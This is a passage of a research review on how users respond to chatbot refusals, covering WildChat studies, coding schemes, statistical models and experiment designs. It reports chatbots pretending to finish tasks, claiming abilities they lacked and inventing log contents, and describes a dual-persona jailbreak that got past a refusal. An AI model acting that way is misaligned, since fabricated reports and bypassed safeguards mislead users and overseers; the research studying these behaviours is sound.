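WildChat's refusals also date from the period when ChatGPT usually began them with an apology or "As an AI language model", so users may react differently to the wording of newer models. A later version, WildChat-4.8M, adds 3.8 million newer conversations, many of them with GPT-4o.

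Estimates of how often the assistants refused vary widely. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that refusals made up about 2.5% of sampled replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% in WildChat. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used an AI model to tag 196,704 English conversations from WildChat and classified 28,141 of them (14%) as immediate refusals with no real exchange afterwards.

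Part of the gap comes from what each study counted. A chat with one request and one refusal counts as a full conversation when a study counts conversations, but as only one reply when it counts replies, and longer chats contribute many replies. The lower estimates also come partly from replies that received positive or negative feedback. A user who leaves after a refusal gives no feedback, so such samples would miss many of the refusals that ended a conversation.

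### How often the next message is a re-request

*RAW* (2026), the study closest to this question, sorts the messages users sent after a refusal and compares them with messages from conversations where the assistant didn't refuse a similar request. In one group of conversations, 61% of the messages after a refusal repeated or rephrased the request. Another 17% escalated it or tried a *jailbreak*, wording meant to get round a model's safety training. Only 4.6% of the messages in the comparison conversations did either of these.

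The percentages leave out empty turns, which made up 41% of the next turns in that group. With empty turns included, only about 36% repeated or rephrased the request. The result therefore depends heavily on whether empty turns are counted, and these figures don't account for users who left.

Most comparisons in *RAW* pair two conversations from the same internet address (77% to 84% in the three largest groups of risky requests). This pairing is useful because it often compares a person's reaction to a refusal with their reaction to an answer. But it also gives more weight to people who send many similar requests, and they may be unusually persistent.

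People often repeat a request when nobody has refused it. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classified users' messages in WildChat conversations with more than one exchange. Excluding opening requests, which the published percentages include, users retried an earlier request in about 43% of messages, usually with some comment on what was wrong. They asked for something new in about 55% and gave positive feedback in fewer than 2%. A high rate of repetition after refusals is therefore weak evidence that the refusals caused the repetition.

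The kind of follow-up also depends on the user's task. In *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild*, Mysore, Das and colleagues (2025) studied writing sessions in Bing Copilot and WildChat. They found that a few kinds of follow-up accounted for most of the variation between sessions: revising the request, exploring the text, asking questions, adjusting the style and adding content.

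A re-request can look just like one of these. A user who types "make it less graphic" after an assistant refuses to write a violent scene is asking for a reduced version of it, but the same words are ordinary editing if the assistant has already written the scene. Someone who codes the user's message has to read the reply before it to tell the two apart.

*RAW* separates shorter refusals from longer ones as a check on its main results, which is the closest it comes to testing wording. The median refusal was 62 characters long for GPT-3.5 and 349 for a version of GPT-4. A 62-character refusal has room for an apology and "I can't assist with that", but hardly for a reason. As with the preference votes, though, length is only a rough guide to what a refusal contains.

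### When the assistant lacks an ability

The most detailed examples of users' replies concern things the assistant couldn't do. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) looked for WildChat conversations in which users seemed to expect an ability the chatbot didn't have, such as opening web pages or running code. AI models screened 11,429 conversations involving Python, and the researchers checked the likely cases by hand and found 450 such conversations.

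A text search found an explicit refusal, such as "I'm unable to", in 138 of the 450 (31%). In many of the others, the chatbot ignored the problem or pretended to have done the task. The study quotes users' reactions but doesn't count them, so it shows some of the ways users react to a refusal but not how common each one is.

Some users removed the obstacle. When the chatbot said it couldn't open a web page, they pasted in the text themselves. Dana would be doing the same if she offered Sam her car, but pasting takes almost no effort and can't offend anyone.

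Another user responded to a refusal by simplifying the calculation. The chatbot had declined to answer a probability question because it couldn't run code and the calculation was too complex to do by hand. The user replied, "please approximate it to the normal distribution and solve it", and the chatbot gave an answer of about 1.62%. As the obstacle idea predicts, the user could tell from the chatbot's reason for refusing what to change.

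Other users didn't believe the reason they were given. When the chatbot declined to decode some text, one wrote, "You are able to give the output just give it." The chatbot replied that it could run a simulation and predict the output, which wasn't true either. A different user kept asking to see the contents of a log file, although the chatbot had explained that the file's name was only a placeholder from its own example. After several requests, the chatbot made some up.

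O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it may be rational to keep asking after a refusal when the user knows that the chatbot makes things up. If a chatbot sometimes claims abilities it lacks, it might also deny abilities it has. A person who says "My car's at the garage" is usually telling the truth, so Dana has less reason to test Sam's account by asking again.

The chatbot often offered Python code instead of a picture, and users reacted in different ways. One seemed to accept that the chatbot couldn't produce a figure. Another, who had asked for a picture of a mathematical function, told the chatbot to "directly draw a plot in this chat window". A third asked for graphs of stock prices over five turns, pasting in new lists of companies each time, and finally suggested that the chatbot take screenshots of its Python results. An alternative can evidently lead to more bargaining when it isn't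 what the user wanted.

An offer can also fail because the assistant can't carry it out. One user asked the chatbot to compare two files stored online, and it told the user to attach them. When the user asked how, the chatbot said it couldn't receive files. The user's question was a reasonable response to the offer, so counting every follow-up as pressure would misclassify it.

O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the same internet address made the same kind of request in more than one conversation.

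| What the user wanted | Conversations with an explicit refusal | Addresses that asked in more than one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Information from the web | 25% | 26 of 144 (18%) |
| A calculation | 26% | 7 of 77 (9%) |
| Code to be run | 36% | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| A picture or other non-text output | 63% | 0 of 62 |

The last row suggests that clear refusals teach people to stop asking, but something besides the refusal rate must affect whether they ask again. The chatbot refused calculations about as rarely as requests for web information, yet the share of addresses that returned with another calculation was only half the share that returned with another web request. People may need web pages more often, for example.

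The researchers note that users who met a clear refusal may instead have stopped using the chatbot or taken the task elsewhere. They would disappear from the data, and their absence would look like learning. While cleaning the data, the researchers removed 47 conversations that began almost identically to another from the same address. This is sensible in a study of the variety of requests, but it could have removed conversations in which people tried again in a new chat after a refusal.

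### Users who say nothing

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, asked people to review their own recent chats, so the study includes cases where the user didn't reply. They collected 511 unsatisfactory responses from 107 people and kept 377, from 94 people, after removing unreliable entries and chats held for fun or testing. All 377 came from GPT-3.5, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

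Participants chose the prompt they had used to try to fix the problem and rated how well it worked. The table covers every kind of dissatisfaction, including wrong answers and poor style.

| What the user did next | Share of responses | Average effectiveness, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Made the request more specific | 38% | 6.0 |
| Nothing further about the problem | 34% | Not rated |
| Pointed out or corrected an error | 15% | 4.2 |
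| Reused the prompt or asked for more | 9% | 4.0 |
| Changed the task | 3% | 5.2 |

Refusals were the reason for dissatisfaction in only 27 cases. After these, users often did nothing further or ended the conversation, as they did after replies that were biased or hard to understand. One person who gave up was "not looking forward to explaining myself any further than my original prompt". That person evidently knew they could give a better justification but didn't think it worth the effort.

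This result and the high rate of re-requests in *RAW* could both be right, even though they seem to conflict. *RAW* gives percentages of the messages that users sent, while Kim and colleagues also include people who sent nothing. Suppose an assistant refuses 100 people, 60 leave without replying, and 24 of the other 40 ask again. Then 60% of the next messages are re-requests, but only 24% of the people asked again.

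The 60 who left may not have accepted the refusal, since users don't always object when a chatbot fails in other ways. Potts and Sudhof set aside the immediate refusals and found 29,640 conversations in which the chatbot had failed to do what the user wanted. In 78% of them, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong.

Many of these users sent no second message in which they could have complained, since 63.5% of all conversations in the sample had only one user turn. In longer conversations, the share of failures without an overt complaint was lower, at 54.7%. An AI model identified the failures, and a stronger model rated 95% of a sample of them as real or plausible, but neither judgment could be checked with the users.

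Users may also stay silent after a confident but false answer because they didn't notice the mistake, whereas someone who reads "I can't help with that" almost certainly knows that they didn't get what they wanted. The 78% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people silently put up with a refusal, but it shows that dissatisfied users often leave no sign of their dissatisfaction in the record.

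Users' own reports support this. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), participants reported a failure in 30% of their conversations with a follow-up and in 12% of those that ended after one exchange. In a public log, those one-exchange failures would look the same as chats where users got their answer and left. Many follow-ups don't necessarily indicate failure either, since one participant sent 16 and still rated the conversation four out of five.

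### Following one conversation closely

An analyst who reads whole conversations can see some of what the counts miss. Erdal's (2025) master's thesis, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, uses conversation analysis to study how WildChat users respond to a chatbot's mistakes. It identifies 24 conversations in which a user treated a reply as wrong and still did so after the chatbot's next attempt, and it analyses six of them turn by turn.

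A user who appears to have left may have started a new chat. In one example, a user asked for a paragraph about a Canadian court case on the right to refuse medical treatment, and the chatbot wrongly wrote that the case concerned sterilisation without consent. The user repeated the name of the case, got the same mistake and left without comment. Twenty-nine seconds later, someone at the same address opened a new chat and asked for the same paragraph in slightly different words.

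This user kept trying in a second chat, perhaps to start again without the chatbot's earlier mistakes in the conversation. Someone who read only the first chat would probably think the user had given up. Users can also open a new chat to ask again after a refusal, and the record of the first chat won't include the repeated request.

The conversation that gave the thesis its title includes a refusal. A user who wanted to improve a laptop for gaming asked the chatbot to read the laptop's manual and say what memory would fit. The chatbot apologised, said it didn't have access to the manual, and suggested checking the manual or searching online. The user answered "Got it" and asked for a link to the manufacturer's support page.

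Erdal reads "Got it" as accepting the reason and closing the matter. The next request is related to the first, but it isn't a re-request because it no longer asks the chatbot to read the manual. It also resembles the chatbot's suggestion to look online. Someone doing a quick count might record only that the user made another request about the same laptop after the refusal, and miss that the user had accepted the refusal.

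The user moved on even though the refusal included an apology and an explanation, which are supposed to encourage another try. This case shows how an explanation can redirect someone who believes it and can't remove the obstacle, but one case can't show that such refusals usually stop people from asking again.

The same user was much less patient with the chatbot's later offers of help than with its honest refusal. The chatbot gave three links in turn, and none of them worked. The user politely reported the first problem, suggested trying the Japanese website after the second, and complained after the third about having to find the page alone.

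Erdal's collection can't show how often any of this happens, because it was built by searching for signs of a mistake, such as a user writing "wrong" or a chatbot apologizing repeatedly. It also includes only conversations with at least three messages from the user, which excludes anyone who gave up sooner. A similar study of refusals would need to include people who said "Got it" or didn't reply.

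### People who were asked to keep trying

*Red-team transcripts* record people deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful replies so that its developer can find weaknesses. The transcripts contain many refusals and many attempts to overcome them, but they may not show what ordinary users do after a refusal, because a red team's task is to think of another approach.

These transcripts are useful for learning which approaches people can invent and which ones work, but not how often an ordinary user would try them. A red-teamer who stopped after the first refusal would be failing at the task, and one who claims to be writing a novel may have no interest in the scene. The street experiments had the same limitation, since the researchers had told the requesters to persist.

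A refusal that gives a specific reason could persuade an ordinary user to stop but give a red-teamer an idea for the next attempt. So even if re-requests rose after explained refusals in red-team transcripts, they might fall in everyday use.

Some ordinary users do try hard to get around refusals, and they may start before the assistant has refused anything. In another of Erdal's cases, a user who wanted to bypass the restrictions on an iPad opened with a 592-word jailbreak prompt, instructing the chatbot to write two replies each time, one normal and one from a version of itself with no limits. When the chatbot refused to write the code in the normal reply but agreed in the other, the user answered only the second, with "Okay make the code".

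Studies of everyday use often leave out adversarial users. Potts and Sudhof excluded conversations they classified as adversarial, and O'Brien and colleagues didn't count prompts that looked like standard jailbreaks. Both choices suit those studies, but they remove some of the most persistent users. Red-team transcripts consist almost entirely of such users.

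## How to test the claim in dialogue corpora

Public chat logs contain thousands of refusals, along with whatever the user did next. A researcher could use them to test whether the wording of a refusal affects the next turn. The researcher would have to compare similar requests to the same model that received differently worded refusals.

### What to count

The unit of analysis is one refusal and the turn that follows it. A reply counts as a refusal if it gives the user none of what they asked for, the rule Li and colleagues used. The main analysis includes only the first refusal in each conversation, because users may react differently after repeated refusals. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people may interpret an occasional refusal as caution but repeated refusals as incompetence.

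Sending no further message after a refusal is also an outcome. The main comparisons in *RAW* cover about 22,200 refusals of risky requests, and users sent another message after only 3,046 of them (14%). Leaving out the other 86% would waste most of the data and could mislead. For example, explanations might satisfy casual users, who then leave, while determined users ask again however the refusal is worded. Re-requests would then make up a larger share of the messages after explained refusals, even though the explanations had not led anyone to ask again.

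Empty messages should count as repeats. *RAW* found that in the group of GPT-3.5 conversations where empty messages were common, the chatbot often responded to one by producing what it had just refused to write. The researcher should mark these cases so that anyone who disagrees can rerun the analysis without them.

### Five features of the refusal

The table lists the features to record and the effect each should have if users respond to wording as research on human refusals suggests.

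| Feature | What the coder records | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Words before the refusal marker | The number, leaving out stock openings such as "I'm sorry, but" | More words, more re-requests |
| Mitigation | Whether there is an apology, hedge or appreciation | Fewer complaints; re-requests could rise or fall |
| Account | None, inability, a rule, or harm | None: more "why?" and unchanged repeats. Inability: more reworded or reduced requests. A rule: more complaints. Harm: more justifications |
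| Alternative offer | None, general, or specific | Specific: more acceptances and fewer re-requests |
| Closing question | None, one about the user's purpose, or one offering something | Fewer users stop; a question about purpose brings more justifications |

The prediction about words before the marker is the least certain, because a chatbot user reads a finished message. A long preface could still lead to re-requests if it sounds reluctant or contains information the user can use. Refusals without a marker need a separate analysis, because there is no point at which to stop counting words.

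Mitigating a refusal may encourage re-requests by making the assistant sound willing to change its mind, but it may also protect the user's face and so make them less inclined to persist. If mitigated refusals were followed by fewer complaints and fewer re-requests, that would favour the explanation based on face.

The predictions about accounts depend on what users can do about the reason they are given. They may be able to supply what the assistant lacks or explain a request that sounds harmful. If the reason is a company rule, they may have nothing to fix, so they may object to the rule itself.

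Coders should record the reason the assistant gave, even if it was wrong, because the user could respond only to the reason they read. In one conversation that O'Brien and colleagues examined, a chatbot refused to collect data from a website, calling this unethical and against OpenAI's policies. It could have said that it had no internet access. The words "As an AI" are not a reason by themselves, and Li and colleagues instruct coders in their codebook to ignore them when classifying the account.

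A specific alternative gives the user something to accept, while "Is there anything else I can help with?" mostly invites a change of subject. A closing question calls for an answer, so fewer users should leave without replying. In the study of creative writers by Qin and colleagues, one version of the chatbot asked writers why they wanted its help and then refused. If an assistant asks the same question after refusing, the user's answer is likely to also serve as a reason for asking again.

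### Nine kinds of next turn

Suppose a user asks for a poem insulting their brother on his birthday. The assistant won't insult a real person but offers a poem that teases him gently.

| Code | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Sends nothing more, or only acknowledges the refusal | "Got it." |
| Change subject | Asks for something unrelated to the refused request | "How long do you bake a lemon cake?" |
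| Accept the alternative | Takes up what the assistant offered | "OK, do the teasing one." |
| Ask why | Asks for the reason or questions it | "Why not?" |
| Repeat | Sends the same request again | The original message, pasted in |
| Reword | Asks for the same thing differently, or supplies something missing | "Write a roast of my brother." |
| Reduce | Asks for less of it, or a milder version | "Just one rude line, then." |
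| Add justification | Gives a new reason to agree | "He does this to me every year." |
| Complain | Criticises the refusal without asking again | "This is ridiculous." |

People can re-request by repeating, rewording or reducing the request, or by adding a justification. One message can do several things, as in "This is ridiculous, he does it to me every year, just give me one line." Coders should mark every code that applies, then choose one main code by a fixed order. A sensible order is re-requests (justified, reduced, reworded, then repeated), acceptances, questions, complaints and changes of subject. Because this order is somewhat arbitrary, the researcher should also analyse each code separately as present or absent.

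Coders should also note whether the refusal invited the re-request, so that helpful refusals don't look weak.

Two existing schemes for coding users' messages could help to find likely re-requests, but neither separates a user who asks for less from one who gives a better reason. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* has a single label for repeating or rephrasing. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) sorts follow-ups into extending the task, retrying or revising it, asking for a variant, and making a new request.

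Changes of subject can be hard to recognise. One useful rule, from *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), is that a message which depends on earlier turns, such as one containing an unexplained "it" or a correction like "not that", can't be a completely new request. A message that makes sense on its own may still repeat the original request word for word, so the coder has to compare it with the refused request. The coder also has to decide when a similar request counts as new. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* counts a second translation into Viennese dialect as new when the text to translate is different.

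### Three invented examples

In the first example, a user sends a link and asks for a summary of the article. The assistant replies, "I can't open links. If you paste the text here, I'll summarise it." The user pastes it in. The refusal has no words before the marker, no mitigation and no closing question, and the account it gives is inability. The offer to summarise pasted text doesn't count as an alternative offer, because the user would get the same summary they asked for. The user's next turn is a reworded request that the refusal invited.

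The second example is the birthday poem, with a fuller refusal. The assistant writes, "I'm sorry, but I can't write insults about a real person, because they could hurt him. I could write a teasing poem instead. Would you like that?" The user replies that the brother asked for a roast, and that four lines would do. The word count is zero once the coder sets aside "I'm sorry, but". The refusal contains an apology, an account based on harm, a specific alternative and a closing question that makes an offer. The user justifies the request and reduces it, so the main code is the justification.

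In the third example, a user asks how to pick a padlock, the assistant replies "I can't help with that," and the user sends nothing more in that chat. The coder records a bare refusal with none of the other features and codes the next turn as "stop". Four minutes later, someone at the same internet address opens a new chat and writes, "The key to my shed snapped off. How do I open the padlock?" An analysis that links the two chats would instead record a re-request with a new justification.

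### The statistical model

A *multinomial* model estimates how likely each of several outcomes is. It compares every other outcome with a reference, which here is stopping:

ln(*P*ₖ / *P*₀) = *a*ₖ + *b*ₖ*W* + *c*ₖ*R* + *d*ₖ*M* + *e*ₖ*H* + *u*ₖ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *P*ₖ and *P*₀ | The probability of outcome *k*, such as rewording, and the probability of stopping |
| ln | The natural logarithm, which keeps the predicted probabilities between 0 and 1 |
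| *a*ₖ | The starting level for outcome *k*, when every other term is zero |
| *W* | The five features of the refusal's wording |
| *R* | The type of request: its topic, and whether it is harmless, borderline or harmful |
| *M* | The exact version of the AI model, and the month |
| *H* | The user's history: earlier refusals and experience with the chatbot |
| *b*ₖ, *c*ₖ, *d*ₖ and *e*ₖ | How strongly each of these is associated with outcome *k* |
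| *u*ₖ | This user's own tendency towards outcome *k*, whatever the refusal says |

The *b* terms measure how the form of a refusal affects what users do next. Suppose that after bare refusals, 20 users reword their request for every 50 who stop. If the *b* for an inability account is 0.405 in the equation for rewording, the ratio rises by a factor of *e*^0.405, or about 1.5, so 30 users reword for every 50 who stop. The ratio can also rise because fewer users stop, so the researcher should also report predicted percentages for all nine outcomes.

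The equation should include the type of request and the version of the model because both affect which users are refused. O'Brien and colleagues found an explicit refusal in 36% of the GPT-3.5 conversations they labelled, compared with 27% of the GPT-4 ones. The equation should also include the month, because in one of the samples in *RAW*, a single version of GPT-4 refused 8% of first requests in November 2023 and 25% in March 2024.

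The effect of a user's growing experience could be mistaken for an effect of refusals. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2025), in *Show or Tell?*, separated 211,414 WildChat requests into the task, its context and the surrounding phrases. Long-term users tended to supply more context in their 20th conversation than in their first. A user who gives reasons after a refusal may therefore have learned to give reasons with any request, whether or not it follows a refusal.

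Estimating the *u* term requires records that identify users. WildChat has hashed IP addresses, but LMSYS-Chat-1M has neither user identifiers nor timestamps. The usual version of the term assumes that a user's persistence is unrelated to the wording of the refusals they receive. That assumption fails if persistent people make riskier requests and get barer refusals, in which case comparing different refusals received by the same person is safer.

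The full model has too many estimates for most samples. Splitting accounts, offers and questions into types turns the five features into nine comparisons, and repeating these in eight equations gives 72 estimates. Across all the models in *RAW*'s main comparisons, only about 8% of the non-empty messages after a refusal were complaints, or roughly 215 messages. The researcher should therefore choose one main test before looking at the data, such as whether specific accounts change the share of users who make any re-request. The researcher can then combine the nine outcomes into four or five groups and use the full set only for very large samples.

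### When the request explains both the wording and the reply

*Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) describes a problem in crisis counselling that applies equally to refusals. Counsellors may use more positive language with friendly clients, who may also be easier to help. Positive language would then be correlated with better results without causing them.

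An assistant might likewise explain its refusals of borderline requests and give bare refusals to harmful ones. In an invented example, half of the users ask again after a refusal of a borderline request and 10% do so after a refusal of a harmful one, however the assistant words it. If 80% of the explained refusals and 20% of the bare ones concern borderline requests, the totals look like this:

| | Borderline requests | Asked again | Harmful requests | Asked again | Total asking again |
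|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 explained refusals | 80 | 40 | 20 | 2 | 42% |
| 100 bare refusals | 20 | 10 | 80 | 8 | 18% |

Explanations have no effect on the rate of re-requests, even though the rate is more than twice as high after refusals that include one. The difference disappears when borderline requests are compared only with other borderline requests, and harmful requests only with other harmful ones.

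Dividing real requests into two groups leaves differences within each group. A nurse's question about overdoses and an anonymous one may both be borderline, but the nurse is more likely to get an explanation and also has more to say in reply. A stricter method is to match requests that are nearly word for word the same. A chatbot's replies vary partly by chance, so the same request can be answered in one conversation and refused in another. *RAW* uses this variation to compare refusals with answers. In its data, one request for a story about a character from the film *Encanto* appears in ten conversations, and the model refused it in nine of them.

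The same approach could compare those nine refusals with one another if their wording differed enough. It wouldn't work for a model like GPT-4o, which refused with almost the same sentence every time. Even when the requests are identical, the researcher should check whether one person sent most of them.

*RAW* gives preliminary estimates for such a comparison. On a November 2023 version of GPT-4, shorter refusals lowered the chance of another message by 16.6 percentage points compared with answering, and longer ones lowered it by 9.6 points. On GPT-3.5, shorter refusals raised it by an estimated 14.3 points, and longer ones barely changed it. The margins of error for shorter and longer refusals overlap within each model, and the difference between them is in opposite directions on the two models, so there is no good evidence yet that length matters. *RAW* also counted any further message,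 including one that changed the subject.

### How many refusals the study needs

Suppose 30% of users ask again after bare refusals and 36% after explained ones. A study would need about 960 refusals of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level.

That figure applies only if every refusal went to a different user. If each user receives three refusals with the same wording, their three responses will resemble one another and add less information than responses from three different users. The *intraclass correlation* measures this resemblance, from 0 for none to 1 for identical responses. With a correlation of 0.2, the required number of refusals rises by a factor of 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.4, to about 1,340 per group.

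Real logs can be much worse, because a few people send many of the requests. The GPT-3.5 sample in *RAW* averages about three conversations per address. Addresses with more than one conversation average nearly eight and account for 76% of all conversations in the sample. Allowing for repeat users made the standard error of the main estimate 6.55 times as large. A researcher should estimate this correction from the log being studied before deciding how many refusals to code.

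The number of refusals needed also depends on the starting rate. If the study includes everyone who left the conversation, the share who ask again may be closer to 10% than 30%. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12%, the same proportional increase, takes about 3,840 refusals per group. Rare features require searching through even more data. At the rate Li and colleagues found, collecting even 500 explanatory prefaces would mean going through about 17,000 refusals.

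Coding mistakes make real differences look smaller. Suppose an AI coder recognises 90% of re-requests (its *sensitivity*) and correctly rejects 90% of other turns (its *specificity*). A true rate of 30% would be measured as 34% (27% correctly recognised plus 7% counted by mistake), and a true rate of 36% as 38.8%. The six-point difference shrinks to 4.8 points, and detecting it requires about 1,580 refusals per group before any allowance for repeat users.

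This calculation assumes that coders make the same mistakes after every kind of refusal. A coder who has just read a long, reasonable explanation may be more likely to see the user's reply as pushy. To prevent this, coders could first see only the original request, a note that the assistant refused, and the user's next turn. They would then read the full refusal to decide whether the user had accepted an offer. At least two people should code several hundred cases, with enough examples of each refusal wording to check whether the error rates differ.

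### Users who try again somewhere else

Some users who stop asking in one chat try again in another or with a different assistant. Many chatbots also let users edit the original request or ask for a new reply, and a log may keep only the final version.

Researchers can find some of these retries in WildChat by using its IP addresses and timestamps. For each refusal, they can search the next 30 minutes for a similar request from the same address, then check whether the results change with a limit of five minutes or a day. A longer limit catches more retries but also more unrelated requests that happen to be similar.

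When some retries are missing from the data, the researcher can work out how many would overturn the result. Suppose 30 of 100 users ask again in the same chat after a bare refusal, and 20 of 100 do so after an explained one. If another 10 users asked again in a new chat after an explanation, and nobody did so after a bare refusal, the difference disappears. That pattern is quite plausible, because an explanation may tell people how to write a better first message.

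### Comparing versions of a model

Companies sometimes change the wording of refusals from one model to the next, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when their models largely stopped apologising. A researcher could compare what users write after a refusal before and after such a change, since the difference in wording would not depend on who was asking.

A new version also refuses different requests, which makes versions hard to compare. GPT-4's March 2023 version refused 11% of the riskiest requests in *RAW*, the November 2023 version 42%, and the January 2024 version 26%. Across these versions, the estimated drop in further messages after a refusal shrank from 17.4 to 13.4 to 9.8 percentage points. The drop may have shrunk because users minded the later refusals less, or because the people refused were different and less bothered by refusals.

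Comparing only requests that both versions refused would help. The researcher could also measure how much users' persistence changed after ordinary answers over the same period, and subtract that from the change after refusals. Jordan (2026) found in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* that whether asking for less succeeds after a refusal varies by model, so users may learn from what has worked before as well as from the wording of the refusal.

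### Randomising the wording

An experiment can remove most of these doubts. Volunteers would use a live assistant for harmless tasks such as planning a trip or editing a letter, knowing that it would sometimes decline things it could do. The software would randomly select which requests to refuse and, separately, how to word each refusal. At the end, the researchers would explain the procedure and help with the refused requests.

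The software could independently include or omit each of four features: an apology, a reason, a specific alternative and a closing question. With 120 people in each of the 16 combinations, every feature would be present for 960 people and absent for 960, so data from the same 1,920 people could be used to test all four. This works as long as the effect of one feature doesn't depend heavily on the others. Testing whether a reason matters more without an alternative, for example, would take far more people.

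Randomising a message shows the effect of the whole message, not only the feature the researcher cares about. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, point out that a rude message may also differ from a polite one in emotional intensity or apparent expertise. Likewise, a refusal that gives a reason may sound more competent than one that doesn't. Using 10 or 20 differently phrased reasons and matching the refusals for length would make it easier to attribute a difference to the reason.

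The user's next turn is also a better outcome to measure than the rest of the conversation, because the assistant's later replies depend on how the user reacts to the refusal. One user may joke and another may swear. Fresh and Shin imagine a therapist and an internet troll who both get a chatbot set to be rude. The therapist calms the exchange down and the troll makes it worse, so their conversations end up very different. Every participant should start with an assistant that has no memory of other conversations.

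An experiment on harmless tasks can't show how users respond to refusals of harmful requests. A company could study these responses by randomising the wording of refusals it would give anyway. *RAW* notes that testing whether to refuse is ethically difficult, since some users would receive risky content, but changing only the wording avoids that. Requests about suicide or self-harm should stay out of such a test, because a badly worded refusal could hurt someone.

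### When the answer is still no

Nothing so far covers a user who asks again and is refused again. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) studied repeated refusals with the roles reversed. A scripted user told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, then declined when it recommended outside help, such as a crisis line or a doctor. Each time the chatbot recommended help again, the user declined again, up to ten times.

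The researchers ran 150 conversations with each of 17 chatbots and counted how many times the scripted user refused outside help before the chatbot stopped recommending it. The averages ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In 27% of the 2,550 conversations, the chatbot was still recommending help after the tenth refusal. The user then changed the subject to medieval history, and in 54% of conversations the chatbot brought up outside help again.

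A study of human users could use the same structure. The assistant would refuse a harmless request each time the participant asked, up to a limit, and then offer a new task to see whether the participant returned to the original request. Anyone still asking at the limit should count as having persisted for at least that long, since nobody knows when they would have stopped. Ten refusals would probably exhaust most people's patience, so a limit of three or four is more realistic.

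The coding is also worth copying. One AI model judged during each conversation whether the chatbot had recommended help again, and another coded all the replies afterwards. They agreed on whether there was a recommendation in 98.6% of replies. A person then coded 100 replies independently, and the researchers kept only the codes on which the person and the AI agreed well, with a score above 0.60 out of 1. By that standard, the explanatory prefaces in the study by Li and colleagues would need a clearer definition before anyone used them to predict re-requests.

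A new test could vary the script's refusals. Every user declined in the same ten ways and in the same order, starting with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." That refusal contains an alternative offer, and most of the chatbots accepted it. All but the three most persistent offered to continue the conversation in at least 82% of their replies after a refusal. If the user had said that therapy cost too much, the chatbots might have suggested free services. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that real people soften, reverse or explain their refusals. They also found that the chatbots asked what was stopping the user from getting help in only 2% of the replies that urged outside help.

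Persistence is not always a fault. Nepal and colleagues think it is hard to justify dropping the subject after one refusal when someone may be in danger. In all five product lines where they tested two versions, the newer version persisted less.

The fixed order also makes it impossible to tell whether a chatbot gave up because of the fourth wording or because it was the fourth refusal. An experiment with human users should choose the wording at random at each refusal. The people who kept asking until the later refusals would be more persistent than the original group, but comparing wordings among them would still be fair because chance would decide which one each person received.
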